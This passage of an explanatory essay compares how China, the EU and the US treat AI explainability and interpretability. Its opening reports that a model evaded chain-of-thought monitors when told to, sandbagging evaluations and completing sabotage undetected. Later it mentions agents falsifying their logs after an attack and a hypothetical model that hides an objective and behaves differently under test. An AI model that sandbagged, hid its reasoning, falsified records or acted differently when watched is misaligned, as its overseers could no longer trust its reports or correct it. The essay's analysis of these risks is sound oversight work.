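Chains of thought are useful in practice because companies can monitor all of them automatically. OpenAI says that it monitors the complete records of its agents' work inside the company, including chains of thought, and that it has added monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all external use of Astra that involves tools. Researchers have to build a new attribution graph for each prompt, so if a model writes down a plan to cheat, reading the text is a far easier way to catch it than building a graph.

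This advantage lasts only while models keep writing down what matters. According to Gizmodo, several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile". In September 2026, OpenAI reported that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being caught, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks undetected.

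The testers had instructed Astra to evade the monitors, so these results do not show that it hides its intentions in normal use. OpenAI found no sign of secret messages hidden in ordinary-looking reasoning. Astra also broke security and safety limits less often than Sol overall. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol. But a model that is better at avoiding the monitors might receive fewer flags, so the lower rate is weaker evidence of good behaviour than it would be for an easily monitored model.

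Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped transformers, in which information can pass through the same layers several times, so that the model can do more work before it writes anything. The experts Fortune interviewed feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could read their models' reasoning steps. They did not claim that it had necessarily made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping chains of thought readable.

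OpenAI concludes from its findings that it is important to develop ways to audit models "beyond examining the model's chain of thought". Mechanistic interpretability is an obvious candidate, but its methods cannot yet replace a monitor that reads everything. The EU's code of practice relies more on written reasoning than on activations, and Astra is a reason to doubt that this priority will suit future models.

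### The same methods in Chinese laboratories

The Qwen team uses the term "mechanistic interpretability" in the same sense as American and European researchers. *Qwen-Scope* describes the field's aim as reverse-engineering the internal computations of language models, which closely matches Rai and colleagues' definition. The team trains its autoencoders on a model's activations and tests features by changing them. It also draws on much of the same research, including work from Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

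Its release includes 14 sets of autoencoders for seven Qwen models, which anyone can download. Outside researchers can therefore check the team's claims about a feature by repeating the intervention. The public cannot do anything similar with filings to the CAC.

The Qwen team's goals are more practical than those of Anthropic's researchers. The team uses features to stop models from mixing languages or repeating themselves endlessly, to detect toxic text, and to find out whether two benchmarks test the same abilities. In its announcement, Alibaba Cloud says that interpretability could drive model development and that one technique made training data about 15 times more efficient. The toolkit's safety uses concern toxic and harmful content, and its main applications do not include deception, hidden objectives or awareness of testing.

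This difference is easy to exaggerate. Google DeepMind's team also judged autoencoders by their usefulness for a specific task, detecting harmful requests, which is close to detecting toxic text. Qwen's autoencoders could serve purposes other than those the Qwen team chose. Sheshadri and colleagues searched for a hidden objective with an autoencoder that someone else had trained on the ordinary version of Llama, and an auditor could use Qwen's autoencoders to search an altered Qwen model in the same way.

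Researchers associated with Fudan University in Shanghai appear to work in the same tradition. In *Llama Scope* (2024), He, Shu and colleagues trained autoencoders on an open Llama model and extracted millions of features. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for comparing mechanistic methods, cites *Llama Scope* alongside Google's similar project, Gemma Scope. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025), apparently also from Fudan, applies the idea of sparse features to attention, which attribution graphs largely leave unexplained. It builds on Anthropic's publications about circuits and features.

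These papers do not show how the Shanghai AI Laboratory, another important Chinese research institute, uses the term, or whether Chinese officials mean the same methods when they write *kejieshixing*. But when a Qwen researcher and an Anthropic researcher disagree about what a feature does, they can settle much of the dispute by suppressing that feature in the same open model and comparing the outputs.

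## A study of 44 American and Chinese documents that measured agreement

*Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares what the American and Chinese governments have written about explainability. It was written for FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. The researchers collected 30 Chinese and 14 American documents in April 2024, read them in the original languages and coded 430 passages, 241 Chinese and 189 American. None of the documents comes from the EU, so the study cannot show whether China and Europe agree.

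Coding a passage means giving it one or more labels for its subject. The researchers adapted their labels from AGORA, an archive of AI governance documents. Some labels name risks and others name governance measures. For each label, they compared the two countries' passages and rated the overlap as strong, moderate or weak. Both countries can write about a subject and still get less than a strong rating if they treat it differently, which seems to be what happened with interpretability. Three of the ratings matter most here:

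| Label | Kind | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Limited user transparency | Risk | Strong |
| Lack of interpretability and explainability | Risk | Moderate |
| Information disclosure | Governance measure | Weak |

### A shared worry without a shared remedy

Both countries worry that users know too little about AI systems, but they agree much less on disclosure, the obvious remedy. In the case of the shopkeeper's loan, an American and a Chinese official might quickly agree that she cannot tell how the bank uses AI. The Chinese official might then suggest that the bank file a description of its algorithm with the regulator, while the American might suggest that it publish its test results voluntarily. Neither would be satisfied with the other's proposal.

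The weak rating could reflect differences in who receives information or what is disclosed, or one country's documents may seldom mention the subject. Each possibility would require different negotiations, and the rating alone is not enough to tell them apart. The rating does not mean that either country opposes disclosure. China already had binding rules on filings and public notices when the researchers collected their documents.

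The Chinese documents treat the lack of interpretability as an inherent problem of AI, while the American ones are more hopeful about basing governance on interpretability. TC260's framework was published too late to be included in the study, but it fits the Chinese pattern. NIST's framework illustrates the American one.

The difference in attitude could affect what each country funds and how it regulates AI. Officials who think opacity is inherent in the technology have reason to prefer controls that don't require understanding the model, such as off switches and restricted permissions. Those who expect researchers to overcome opacity have more reason to fund that work and to write rules that rely on the resulting tools. The contrast is only partial, because TC260 also asks companies to keep improving explainability.

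The researchers' advice to diplomats hardly touches the subject. They had published a version for policymakers through the Oxford Martin School in January 2025, *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* (Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues, 2025). It makes four main recommendations:

- official talks on matters such as testing models for dangerous capabilities and keeping those capabilities from non-state actors
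- discussions of technical standards for reliability, robustness and adversarial testing
- industry talks with Chinese companies, particularly on content provenance, meaning where a text or image came from
- unofficial "Track II" talks, usually between academics and former officials, on new approaches to safety and governance

None of the four mentions explainability or interpretability by name, although the last leaves room for them. Content provenance is the closest to transparency, but it concerns whether AI made something, not how the AI works. A commentary on the website China-US Focus goes further and suggests that the two governments start their technical talks with reliability, controllability and explainability. A shared worry is enough to start such talks. But the two delegations would have to decide early on what they wanted explained, or they could agree on wording about explainability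 that each side then carried out differently.

### How much the ratings can support

The label for interpretability and explainability covers both how a system works and what its output means, two things that NIST's framework separates. A passage about the insides of a neural network therefore gets the same label as one about helping a loan officer understand a score of 540. If the American documents had 20 passages on the reasons for individual decisions and the Chinese documents had 20 on the insides of networks, the two countries would seem equally interested in the same subject, while separate labels would show no overlap.

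There is good reason to merge explainability and interpretability, because Chinese authors use *kejieshixing* for both, and a coder going by the word alone would have had to guess which was meant. However, the coder could often have told them apart by checking whether a passage was about, for example, network layers or a letter to a customer.

Siddiqui and colleagues did not compute formal inter-coder reliability, which measures how consistently different people label the same passages. A common measure is Cohen's kappa:

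κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of passages on which two coders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses the label. Suppose two coders read 100 passages and decide whether each concerns a model's internal computation. Both say yes to 10 and no to 75, the first coder alone says yes to 8, and the second alone to 7. They agree on 85 per cent of the passages. The first says yes 18 times and the second 17 times, so chance alone would produce agreement on 0.18 × 0.17 + 0.82 × 0.83, or about 71 per cent. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71), or about 0.48, which most researchers would call only moderate. Kappa is often low despite high raw agreement when a label is rare, as internal computation probably is in policy documents.

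Without this figure, nobody can say how likely a second team would be to rate interpretability strong or weak instead of moderate, though the ratings may still be right. Turning labelled passages into a rating also takes judgement, which kappa for the labels would not test.

The Chinese collection has about twice as many documents as the American one but only 56 per cent of the coded passages, because the American documents yielded 13.5 passages each on average and the Chinese ones about 8. The small size of the American collection is a bigger concern than this imbalance, because one long document could supply a large share of the passages used to represent the American view.

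The collection also mixes government texts with company papers. If a Chinese ministry calls models opaque and an American company says it hopes to explain its own, the contrast may be between regulators and businesses as much as between countries. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024), a study of AI risks in American, Chinese and European texts, analyses company and government policies separately before comparing them. Separating the 44 documents this way would leave few in each group but show whether the two governments differ.

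The ratings are best read as a description of AI policy in April 2024. The data predate all three versions of TC260's framework and date from when President Biden's executive order on AI was in force. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the date of the Oxford version, and the conference paper notes the change. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025) argues that fast-changing rules make "any static work obsolete", and proposes a taxonomy that people can reapply as the rules change.

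Siddiqui and colleagues present the Oxford version as an analysis from "one specific angle", the search for significant common ground, and they set aside topics that are too sensitive or bound up with existing tensions. That is sensible for choosing what diplomats should discuss, but it makes their recommendations a poor guide to how much the two countries disagree overall.

### Comparisons that include the EU

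No published study appears to have used the same method to rate Chinese and EU documents on explainability. The nearest is a comparison of 11 sets of AI rules, published by Digital Policy Alert, a database run by a Swiss non-profit. The rules include the AI Act and three Chinese regulations, on recommendation algorithms, deep synthesis (AI-generated or altered media) and generative AI. *Governments prioritise different OECD AI Principles* (Fritz and Giardini, 2024) explains the method. The team tagged every provision using a list of more than 70 possible requirements, then matched each requirement to one of the five AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries.

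Giardini, Fischer and Fritz (2024) report in *Two AI Transparency Concerns that Governments Should Align On* that China and the EU each devote 15 per cent of their requirements to transparency, compared with less than 10 per cent in the United States. Both China and the EU require some disclosure of how AI systems work, but the team found a right for affected people to request this information only in the AI Act, not in the three Chinese regulations.

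That difference results partly from which laws the team chose. The 11 rulebooks include neither the PIPL nor the GDPR, both of which contain a right to an explanation.

Giardini and colleagues distinguish whether an AI system is in use from how it works, two questions that the word "transparency" often conflates. This improves on a single label, but "how it works" still covers a service's general rules, the reasons for one refusal and the computation inside a network. In *The Anatomy of AI Rules*, Giardini and Fritz (2024) find that governments differ in their priorities, in the requirements they choose for the same principle, and in the details of the same requirement. Disagreement about what to explain could go unnoticed at any of these levels.

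Other comparisons of China and the EU are further from the subject. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* found 314 kinds of risk in eight government and 16 company policies, but it does not cover who must explain what to whom. Du's doctoral dissertation, *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025), counts how often official texts mention various themes. For example, cross-border data flows account for 32.6 per cent of the EU's mentions of global matters, and binding legislation accounts for 37.9 per cent of China's mentions of regulatory approaches. These percentages have different bases, so they cannot be compared.

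The World Economic Forum's *Can China and Europe find common ground on AI ethics?* (2021) finds that a Chinese expert committee and the European Commission's expert group both endorse transparency but prescribe different methods. *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science* (2021), which also compares ethical principles, warns of "presumed consensualism" around them. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in China and the European Union* (Roberts, Cowls and colleagues, 2021) contrasts China's main aim of fostering innovation with the EU's emphasis on fundamental rights. These different aims could well lead China and the EU to address opacity in different ways.

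Western governments are vague about explanations even when they write about them at length. *Explainability in AI Policies* (2023) reviews documents from the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom, and finds "coarse notions" of explanation and no consensus on what makes an explanation valid. Some of the difference between Chinese and American texts may therefore come from imprecise wording in both.

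### Coding the passages again

A second team could code the 430 passages again with a separate label for each of the four things that somebody might explain: the use of AI, the general rules of a service, a particular decision and the internal computation. It would also need a label for "unclear", or coders would force vague passages into a category. Texts discussed earlier show how this might work:

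| Passage | What somebody must explain | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| China's measures on labelling AI-generated content | The use of AI | Anyone who sees the content |
| Recommendation rules, Article 12, on explainable ranking rules | General rules | Users |
| Recommendation rules, Article 17, on major effects on users | Probably the particular decision | The user affected |
| Generative AI measures, Article 19, on how the algorithm works | General rules, possibly the internal computation | Inspectors |
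| NIST on what an output means | None exactly; general rules are closest | Users |

Two people who read the original language should label each passage independently, and the team should report kappa for every label. It should also record who receives the explanation, whether the text is binding, and whether a government or a company wrote it. Readers could judge the ratings better if the passages were printed beside them. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024), another comparison of the two countries, does something similar, printing example quotations under each topic.

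The moderate rating for interpretability is the most likely to change. If the Chinese passages mostly concern neural networks and the American ones mostly concern explaining decisions to people, the difference in attitude could largely disappear, because it is reasonable to be pessimistic about the first and optimistic about the second. If both sets concern internal computation, the disagreement is real and more important than the current rating reflects. There may also be too few passages on internal computation to support any rating, in which case the result should be "not enough evidence".

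The rating for user transparency would probably stay strong if the study covered only telling users about the use of AI, which is easy to describe and hard to object to. It might be weaker for explaining the reasons behind particular decisions. The weak rating for disclosure might rise if the study covered only disclosure to the state. In April 2024, Chinese companies were filing their algorithms with the CAC, and Biden's order required developers of the most powerful models to report safety test results to the federal government. That similarity ended, at least on paper, when Trump revoked the order.

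The team could then add the GDPR, the AI Act and its code of practice, and the PIPL if the original collection lacks it. China and the EU would probably overlap more on explaining particular decisions than on explaining internal computation, since both give people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions. A study of legal texts alone would not show how companies apply them. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (2026) goes further for China and the United Kingdom by analysing the entries in their public registers as well as the policies behind them. The British entries are more extensive, so the comparison partly reflects what each government chose to publish.

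## Interpretability in international statements and dialogues

The 44-document study compared texts that each government wrote for itself. China, the EU and other governments have also endorsed joint statements, which required them to approve the same wording. Groups of Chinese and Western scientists have published joint texts too, some of which discuss methods in much more detail.

### A single mention at Bletchley

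China, the EU and the United States supported the declaration of the first AI Safety Summit, which met at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 28 countries and the EU as participants. It uses the word "explainability" once and never uses "interpretability". The participants recognise that "transparency and explainability" need attention, together with fairness, privacy, human oversight and other concerns, but do not specify what anyone should explain or to whom.

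This mention follows a passage on AI in daily life, including housing, employment and health. In the next paragraph, the participants attribute the risks of the most advanced models partly to capabilities that "are not fully understood and are therefore hard to predict". TC260 similarly linked opacity to unpredictability a year later. But the Bletchley participants agreed to respond by studying the risks and testing the models, with better metrics and "tools for safety testing". They also encourage developers to be transparent about their plans to measure and reduce dangerous capabilities, which a company can do without knowing how its model works inside.

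The declaration therefore treats explainability as an everyday concern, although safety researchers most want to understand the advanced models. The participants promised to support an international research network on the safety of these models, and interpretability research would fit within it. The declaration is not binding, and the participants accept that their approaches "may differ based on national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". China could act on it by collecting algorithm filings, and the EU by ensuring that refused borrowers get an explanation, so neither had to change its plans to sign.

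### China's initiative in two languages

A couple of weeks before the summit, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) set out China's position that "R&D entities should improve the explainability and predictability of AI". The same sentence calls for AI to remain under human control. The Initiative specifies who should improve explainability, which the Bletchley participants did not do, but it doesn't specify who should receive the explanation or how anyone would check it.

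The ministry's Chinese text of the initiative uses *kejieshixing* (可解释性) for "explainability". It differs from the English in a few places that matter here:

| Chinese text | Official English | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 不断提高人工智能可解释性和可预测性 | "improve the explainability and predictability of AI" | The Chinese has "constantly" (不断) |
| 可审核、可监督、可追溯、可信赖 | "trustworthy AI technologies that can be reviewed, monitored, and traced" | 监督 can also mean "supervise", and trustworthiness is one of four parallel properties |
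| 严格遵守他国法律，接受他国法律管辖 | "strictly abide by their laws" | The Chinese adds that suppliers should accept other countries' legal jurisdiction |

TC260's framework implements this initiative, and the missing "constantly" probably explains why it calls for explainability and predictability to be "constantly improved". That open-ended goal seems to come from the initiative, a diplomatic text in which vagueness does little harm.

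If a Chinese company sold a credit scoring system to an Austrian bank, the jurisdiction clause in the initiative's Chinese text would call for the company to submit to European law, including any requirements for explanations. The clause may be aimed more at American technology companies operating abroad, since it is part of a passage on national sovereignty, but European negotiators can still cite it.

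China has kept using the initiative at the United Nations. The UN circulated it as a General Assembly document with the same English wording on explainability, although circulation does not mean that members endorse it. Two years after the initiative's launch, China (2025) reproduced the Chinese text in a contribution to a UN panel on science and technology.

By then the Chinese government had also promoted a longer programme, the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025), which the World AI Conference and an accompanying high-level meeting released in July 2025. One of its 13 points calls for more investment in research and development and for efforts to "enhance the interpretability, transparency, and safety of AI". The switch from "explainability" to "interpretability" may only be a translator's choice, since the Chinese versions of both texts very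 probably use *kejieshixing*.

The reference to investment is more informative than the change of word. The plan mentions interpretability alongside research spending, whereas the initiative only called on developers to improve it. Interpretability scientists would ask for research money, though the plan does not give an amount or name a method. Like TC260, the plan separates interpretability from transparency.

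Elsewhere in the plan, China encourages countries to set up joint laboratories and "mutual recognition platforms for safety assessment". Both appear under help for developing countries, not under safety research. Laboratories could not sensibly recognise each other's certificates until they agreed on a test. For example, a Chinese laboratory might certify that a model's explanations are faithful because two post-hoc tools agree, while a French one might insist on testing them by changing values inside the network. The plan also supports more dialogue between national standards bodies and a role for ISO and IEC, which would be the obvious place to agree on a test.

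### Explanations at the UN, transparency in Paris

The clearest joint commitment on explaining decisions is in the March 2024 UN General Assembly resolution *Seizing the Opportunities of Safe, Secure and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence Systems for Sustainable Development*. The United States proposed it, China was among more than 120 co-sponsors, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote. The resolution describes trustworthy AI as "explainable", among other qualities, and encourages transparency and understandability in systems that make or support decisions affecting users, including by giving people notice and an explanation.

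That passage describes a problem like the shopkeeper's. It covers systems that only support a decision, so unlike the GDPR right, it would apply if a loan officer looked at her score and then made up his own mind. But the resolution is not binding, so she could not enforce it against her bank. It also concerns explanations to users, so states can follow it without funding research on how neural networks work internally.

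China and the EU both endorsed the statement of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, while the United States and the United Kingdom did not. The signatories wanted AI to be open, inclusive, transparent, ethical and safe, among other things, but they did not ask for explanations. The Paris text is weaker on this subject than the Bletchley Declaration, which at least includes the word "explainability".

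Bilateral talks between China and the EU have produced little on interpretability. They discussed AI at their high-level digital dialogue in September 2023, but the Commission's account emphasised ethical use and human rights more than ways to explain models. Their July 2025 summit produced a joint statement on climate change but none on AI. Explainability would be a natural subject for them because both give some people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. They could compare what the Austrian and Beijing courts demanded in the cases of CK and Tang without discussing anyone's most advanced models.

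### What scientists ask for

The International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought Chinese and Western scientists together since 2023. Participants have included Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and the British computer scientist Stuart Russell. In Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed red lines that no AI system should cross, such as copying itself without human approval or helping people build weapons of mass destruction. They also proposed that no system should mislead its designers or regulators about its ability to cross the other red lines.

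The scientists put the burden of proof on developers and named several kinds of evidence, including rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees and mathematical proofs, but did not single out mechanistic interpretability. Their red line on deception is still a strong argument for it, because tests of a model's answers can miss deception. At their next meeting, in Venice in September 2024, the scientists called for research into ways for states to verify safety claims made by developers and other states.

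The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) is closer to the concerns of interpretability researchers. It came out of a conference in Singapore and covers how to assess risks, build trustworthy systems and control them after release. Its agenda includes the study of models' internal workings. Ya-Qin Zhang and his Tsinghua colleague Xue Lan were among the leading contributors, and Fazl Barez of Oxford, the first author of the survey of interpretability discussed earlier, took part. The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, likewise treats interpretability as research into how models function internally, and describes the methods as immature. The EU and about 30 governments, including China's, nominated advisers for the report's first full edition in January 2025.

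In this small sample, scientists name methods more often than governments do. This is partly because a research agenda is meant to name methods, while a summit statement needs wording that every delegation can accept. Authorship also seems to matter, since the Beijing statement on red lines is about as short as a summit declaration but still describes the evidence that developers should provide. Similarly, the EU's code of practice is an official text, but independent experts led the drafting and it refers to activations and gradients.

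The Chinese scientists' participation is good evidence that some leading researchers in China mean the same thing by interpretability as their Western colleagues. It is weaker evidence of what the Chinese government means by it, because Yao, Zhang and Xue signed as individuals and CAC officials do not have to interpret *kejieshixing* as they do.

### Proposals to begin with explainability

Some Chinese scholars want the subject on the official agenda. Sun and Zhang's *AI: What Should Be Discussed?* (2024), the China-US Focus commentary mentioned earlier, comes from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy. It divides the possible topics into the safety of the technology and the security of its applications. On the technology, it proposes that the two governments first discuss reliability, controllability and explainability, including "their respective concerns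 and expected solutions", then discrimination and ethics, and then the control of extremely capable systems.

This order suggests that they consider explainability one of the easier subjects. They worry that official talks turn political and that American technology restrictions draw attention away from shared risks. Discussion of a technical problem that engineers in both countries already recognise might be less affected by this. Fudan University's *Advancing global AI governance through joint endeavors* (2025), for instance, cites the black box problem as a prominent example of AI's inherent risks.

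Sun and Zhang do not define explainability, so their proposal could lead to talks about letters explaining decisions to customers or about circuits in a neural network. They suggest holding unofficial Track II meetings before the official ones to "clarify points of divergence", and using case studies to keep the discussion on specific situations. If both delegations had to explain the same refused loan, they would soon discover whether they wanted the same kind of explanation.

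Americans with experience of such talks have other priorities. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat, polled 13 people for the newsletter ChinaTalk before the presidents' summit in September 2026. Seven were former US officials who had taken part in government dialogues with China, and six worked on AI safety or in Track II talks. They rated each of 12 topics from 1 to 5 on the chance of meaningful progress between the governments and on its importance in reducing serious risks.

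Both groups broadly agreed that cooperation was valuable, but the former officials gave a better than even chance only to nuclear risk and the use of new models to repair weaknesses in open-source software. The Track II group was more optimistic about nearly every topic. The leading topics on the two ratings combined were chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats; biosecurity controls on models; non-state actors; and nuclear risk. Kimmel does not mention explainability or interpretability among these.

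The poll is small, and Kimmel found the participants through his own contacts and their referrals. All the former officials were American, so their ratings cannot show what Chinese officials would consider feasible. The poll is still a useful counterweight to Sun and Zhang, because people who have negotiated with China seem to favour specific dangers over general properties of the technology as topics.

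Kimmel also warns that an agreement "based on terms the countries define differently carries little weight". His examples of ambiguous words include "controllability" and "reliability", two of the three subjects that Sun and Zhang would discuss first. One government may use them to mean protecting users, while the other means protecting its own technology from foreign threats.

### One dialogue with two names

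China and the United States agreed in May 2026 to hold a formal dialogue on AI, China's foreign ministry confirmed (South China Morning Post, 2026). Their teams discussed AI during trade consultations that September, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the exchanges as candid and constructive. A few days later, during President Xi's state visit to Washington, the governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents.

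The US and China gave the dialogue different names. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) calls it only a dialogue on artificial intelligence, for exchanging views on risks and benefits. The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry replied more carefully that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

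This disagreement is fairly harmless, because both sides know they are discussing the same technology. It could still confuse researchers, who usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. With explainability, by contrast, the delegations could use the same word for different things and have no reason to notice.

The plans for the next meeting focused mainly on testing and human control. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, expected the governments to exchange best practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Bessent did not mention interpretability, but it could come up in that exchange, since looking inside a model is one way to evaluate it.

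Interpretability also does not appear in the reported results of the meeting between Xi and Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for cooperation against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day, Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that nobody had given details of what these would be or how they would apply.

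Bessent also said the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the governments did not include this in any written statement. Kitsch Liao, an Atlantic Council analyst interviewed by VOA, feared that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. As with the loan officer who may overrule a score, requiring a person to approve the decision does not specify how much that person must understand.

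The incident channel may create a more immediate need for explanations. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, suggests in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that an agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country would be a likely reason to use the channel. He adds that both governments would first need to require companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for notifying each other.

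If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese hospital's network, Chinese officials would want to know whether anyone had ordered the attack. The company could hand over the agent's logs and the instructions it had given the agent, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 tried to falsify their logs, according to the same VOA report. The model's activations might help investigators work out what the agent was trying to do. Chinese officials would then need either access to the model or a reason to trust the American account of it.

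## Whether the shared vocabulary creates a false consensus

Officials investigating an AI agent's break-in and a shopkeeper disputing a refused loan could both say that they want AI to be explainable. They would hardly accept the same document as an explanation. The table below compares what the main laws, standards and research ask for:

| Source | What somebody must explain | To whom | For what purpose | Who can check |
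|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU law, rights of individuals | The procedure and principles behind one decision | The person affected | To understand and contest it | An authority or court with access; the person can check only her own data |
| EU law, duties of AI providers | What a system or model can do, its limits and how to interpret its output | Deployers, overseers, the AI Office | Proper use and supervision | Deployers in part; the AI Office for general-purpose models |
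| Chinese binding rules, duties to users | The rules of a service, and decisions with a major effect | Users and the public | To choose and object | Courts, case by case |
| Chinese binding rules, duties to the state | The algorithm's data, mechanisms and risks | The CAC and inspectors | Supervision and responsibility | Inspectors with access to records and systems |
| China's AI Safety Governance Framework | Internal structure, reasoning logic, interfaces and results | Not specified | Prediction, correction and accountability | Not specified |
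| ISO/IEC standards | The reasons for a system's behaviour | "A given human audience" | Depends on the audience | Not specified |
| Mechanistic interpretability | The computation that causes a behaviour | Researchers and evaluators | To find failures that outputs do not reveal | Anyone who can change values inside the same model |

These differences depend more on who receives the explanation than on the country. A Chinese user and a European borrower ask for similar things, and neither would learn much from the documents companies send to their governments.

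### A circuit diagram for the shopkeeper

A complete circuit diagram of the bank's neural network would show every feature, every connection and how much each contributed to the shopkeeper's score. Nobody can draw one for a large model today. The diagram would be perfectly faithful, but the bank could not meet its duty by sending it to her, because the Court of Justice rejected this kind of formula and step-by-step description in CK's case. A Chinese judge looking for a "moderate" explanation would probably not accept it either.

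However, the bank could use the diagram to write her a better letter. Suppose the network had learned the 30-point penalty for businesses that are both new and highly indebted, which the bank's earlier letters left out. Researchers who found the component that applies the penalty could switch that component off and run her application again. Her score would rise from 540 to 570, which is a pass. The bank could then tell her in one sentence that she would have got the loan without an extra deduction for new businesses with high debts.

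She has no use for the diagram, but a supervisory authority could use it to check the letter. Somebody would still have to translate the diagram into plain language and might get it wrong, so the authority should test the sentence she receives as well as the diagram.

### A counterfactual for the safety researchers

Now suppose the bank assesses applications with a language model that has learned to favour people who are likely to pay late fees. The model also behaves differently when it detects a test. The bank gives safety researchers the explanation it sent to the shopkeeper, that another year in business would have got her the loan. They add a year to her time in business, change nothing else, and the model approves the loan, so the explanation is valid.

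It tells them almost nothing about the hidden objective. If f is the model, x the original application and x′ the altered one, the explanation establishes only that

f(x) = refuse and f(x′) = approve

Any model that gives these two answers would have the same explanation, regardless of how it reached them or what it did with other applications. If an application consisted of just 20 yes-or-no facts, there would be 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible applications. A thousand such letters would cover at most 2,000, less than 0.2 per cent. Researchers can often generalise from a sample, but not safely if the model behaves differently on the cases that testers choose.

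Counterfactuals are more useful to researchers who already suspect something. They could submit the same application with and without signs of a test and see whether the answer changes. The experiments with planted hints worked similarly. But researchers have to guess which change matters, and a hidden objective may depend on something they have not thought of.

Switching off a component inside a network is also a counterfactual test. The researchers ask what the model would have done if an internal value had been different, and the shopkeeper asks the same about her application. In both cases, someone can specify a change, predict the result and then make the change. Lawyers and scientists could therefore agree on the form of a test even though they apply it to different things.

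### Where the meanings overlap

The most important overlap is faithfulness. The Court of Justice, TC260 and mechanistic interpretability researchers would all reject a plausible explanation of a computation that never took place, but only the researchers have a regular way of checking whether an explanation has this fault.

Tracing faults is another shared aim, in both TC260's framework and the EU's code of practice. If the bank's model suddenly started refusing florists, an inspector, the bank's engineers and interpretability researchers could all start with the same logs and refused applications. Each group could use the others' findings, but the inspector and the engineers could stop once they had identified who was responsible and restored the old version, while the researchers would continue until they knew what the new version computed when it processed the word "flowers".

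EU lawmakers, TC260 and safety researchers also want the people who oversee a model to notice when its output is wrong, and the same tool could help all three. For example, a linear probe might warn the loan officer when the model's activations resemble those behind its past mistakes. The officer would not need to understand the activations, but somebody would have to test how often the warnings were right.

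### The false-consensus argument

The argument that the shared vocabulary misleads people has three premises:

1. Governments, standards bodies and researchers use the same word.
2. They want different things explained.
3. They will act differently when they carry out what they agreed, and the work of one will not satisfy another.

If all three are true, a statement that everyone endorses contains less agreement than it seems to.

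The first premise is truer of political texts than of laws. Declarations and initiatives call for "explainability" in general, as does TC260's framework. Binding rules are usually more specific, as the table shows. China's recommendation rules do use the term *kejieshixing*, but they only encourage companies to pursue explainability.

The second premise is well supported as a claim about professions, but much less so as a claim about countries. The Beijing Internet Court and the Court of Justice made similar demands, and the Qwen team works much like Anthropic's researchers. A Qwen researcher would probably agree on a definition of interpretability more easily with an Anthropic researcher than with a Chinese official who handles algorithm filings.

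The best evidence for the third premise comes from inside one country. When asked for the reasons behind a decision, the platform in Tang's case gave information from its filing, and the judges could not connect that information to the decision. A company that has explained its algorithm to the state may sincerely believe that it has already explained its decisions. The premise is largely untested between governments, because nobody has found out whether China and the EU would carry out the Bletchley Declaration's line on explainability in incompatible ways.

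A consensus is false only if somebody is mistaken about it, and the three premises do not establish that anyone is. Two negotiators who know they mean different things by the same term have made a vague agreement, perhaps a useful one. The Bletchley participants accepted in writing that their approaches might differ, which suggests they did not expect uniform action. There is no direct evidence that Chinese and European negotiators have misunderstood each other about explainability. The greater risk is that people who read the text later, such as officials who have to draw up a budget from it, will misunderstand it.

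### Agreement without a shared theory

Sunstein (1994), in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, argues that people who disagree about basic principles can live under the same law by making "incompletely theorized agreements". For example, people can support the same rule protecting endangered species whether they value nature for its own sake, want stable ecosystems or think an obscure species might yield a medicine. By this reasoning, the official, the judge and the researcher do not need a common philosophy of explanation.

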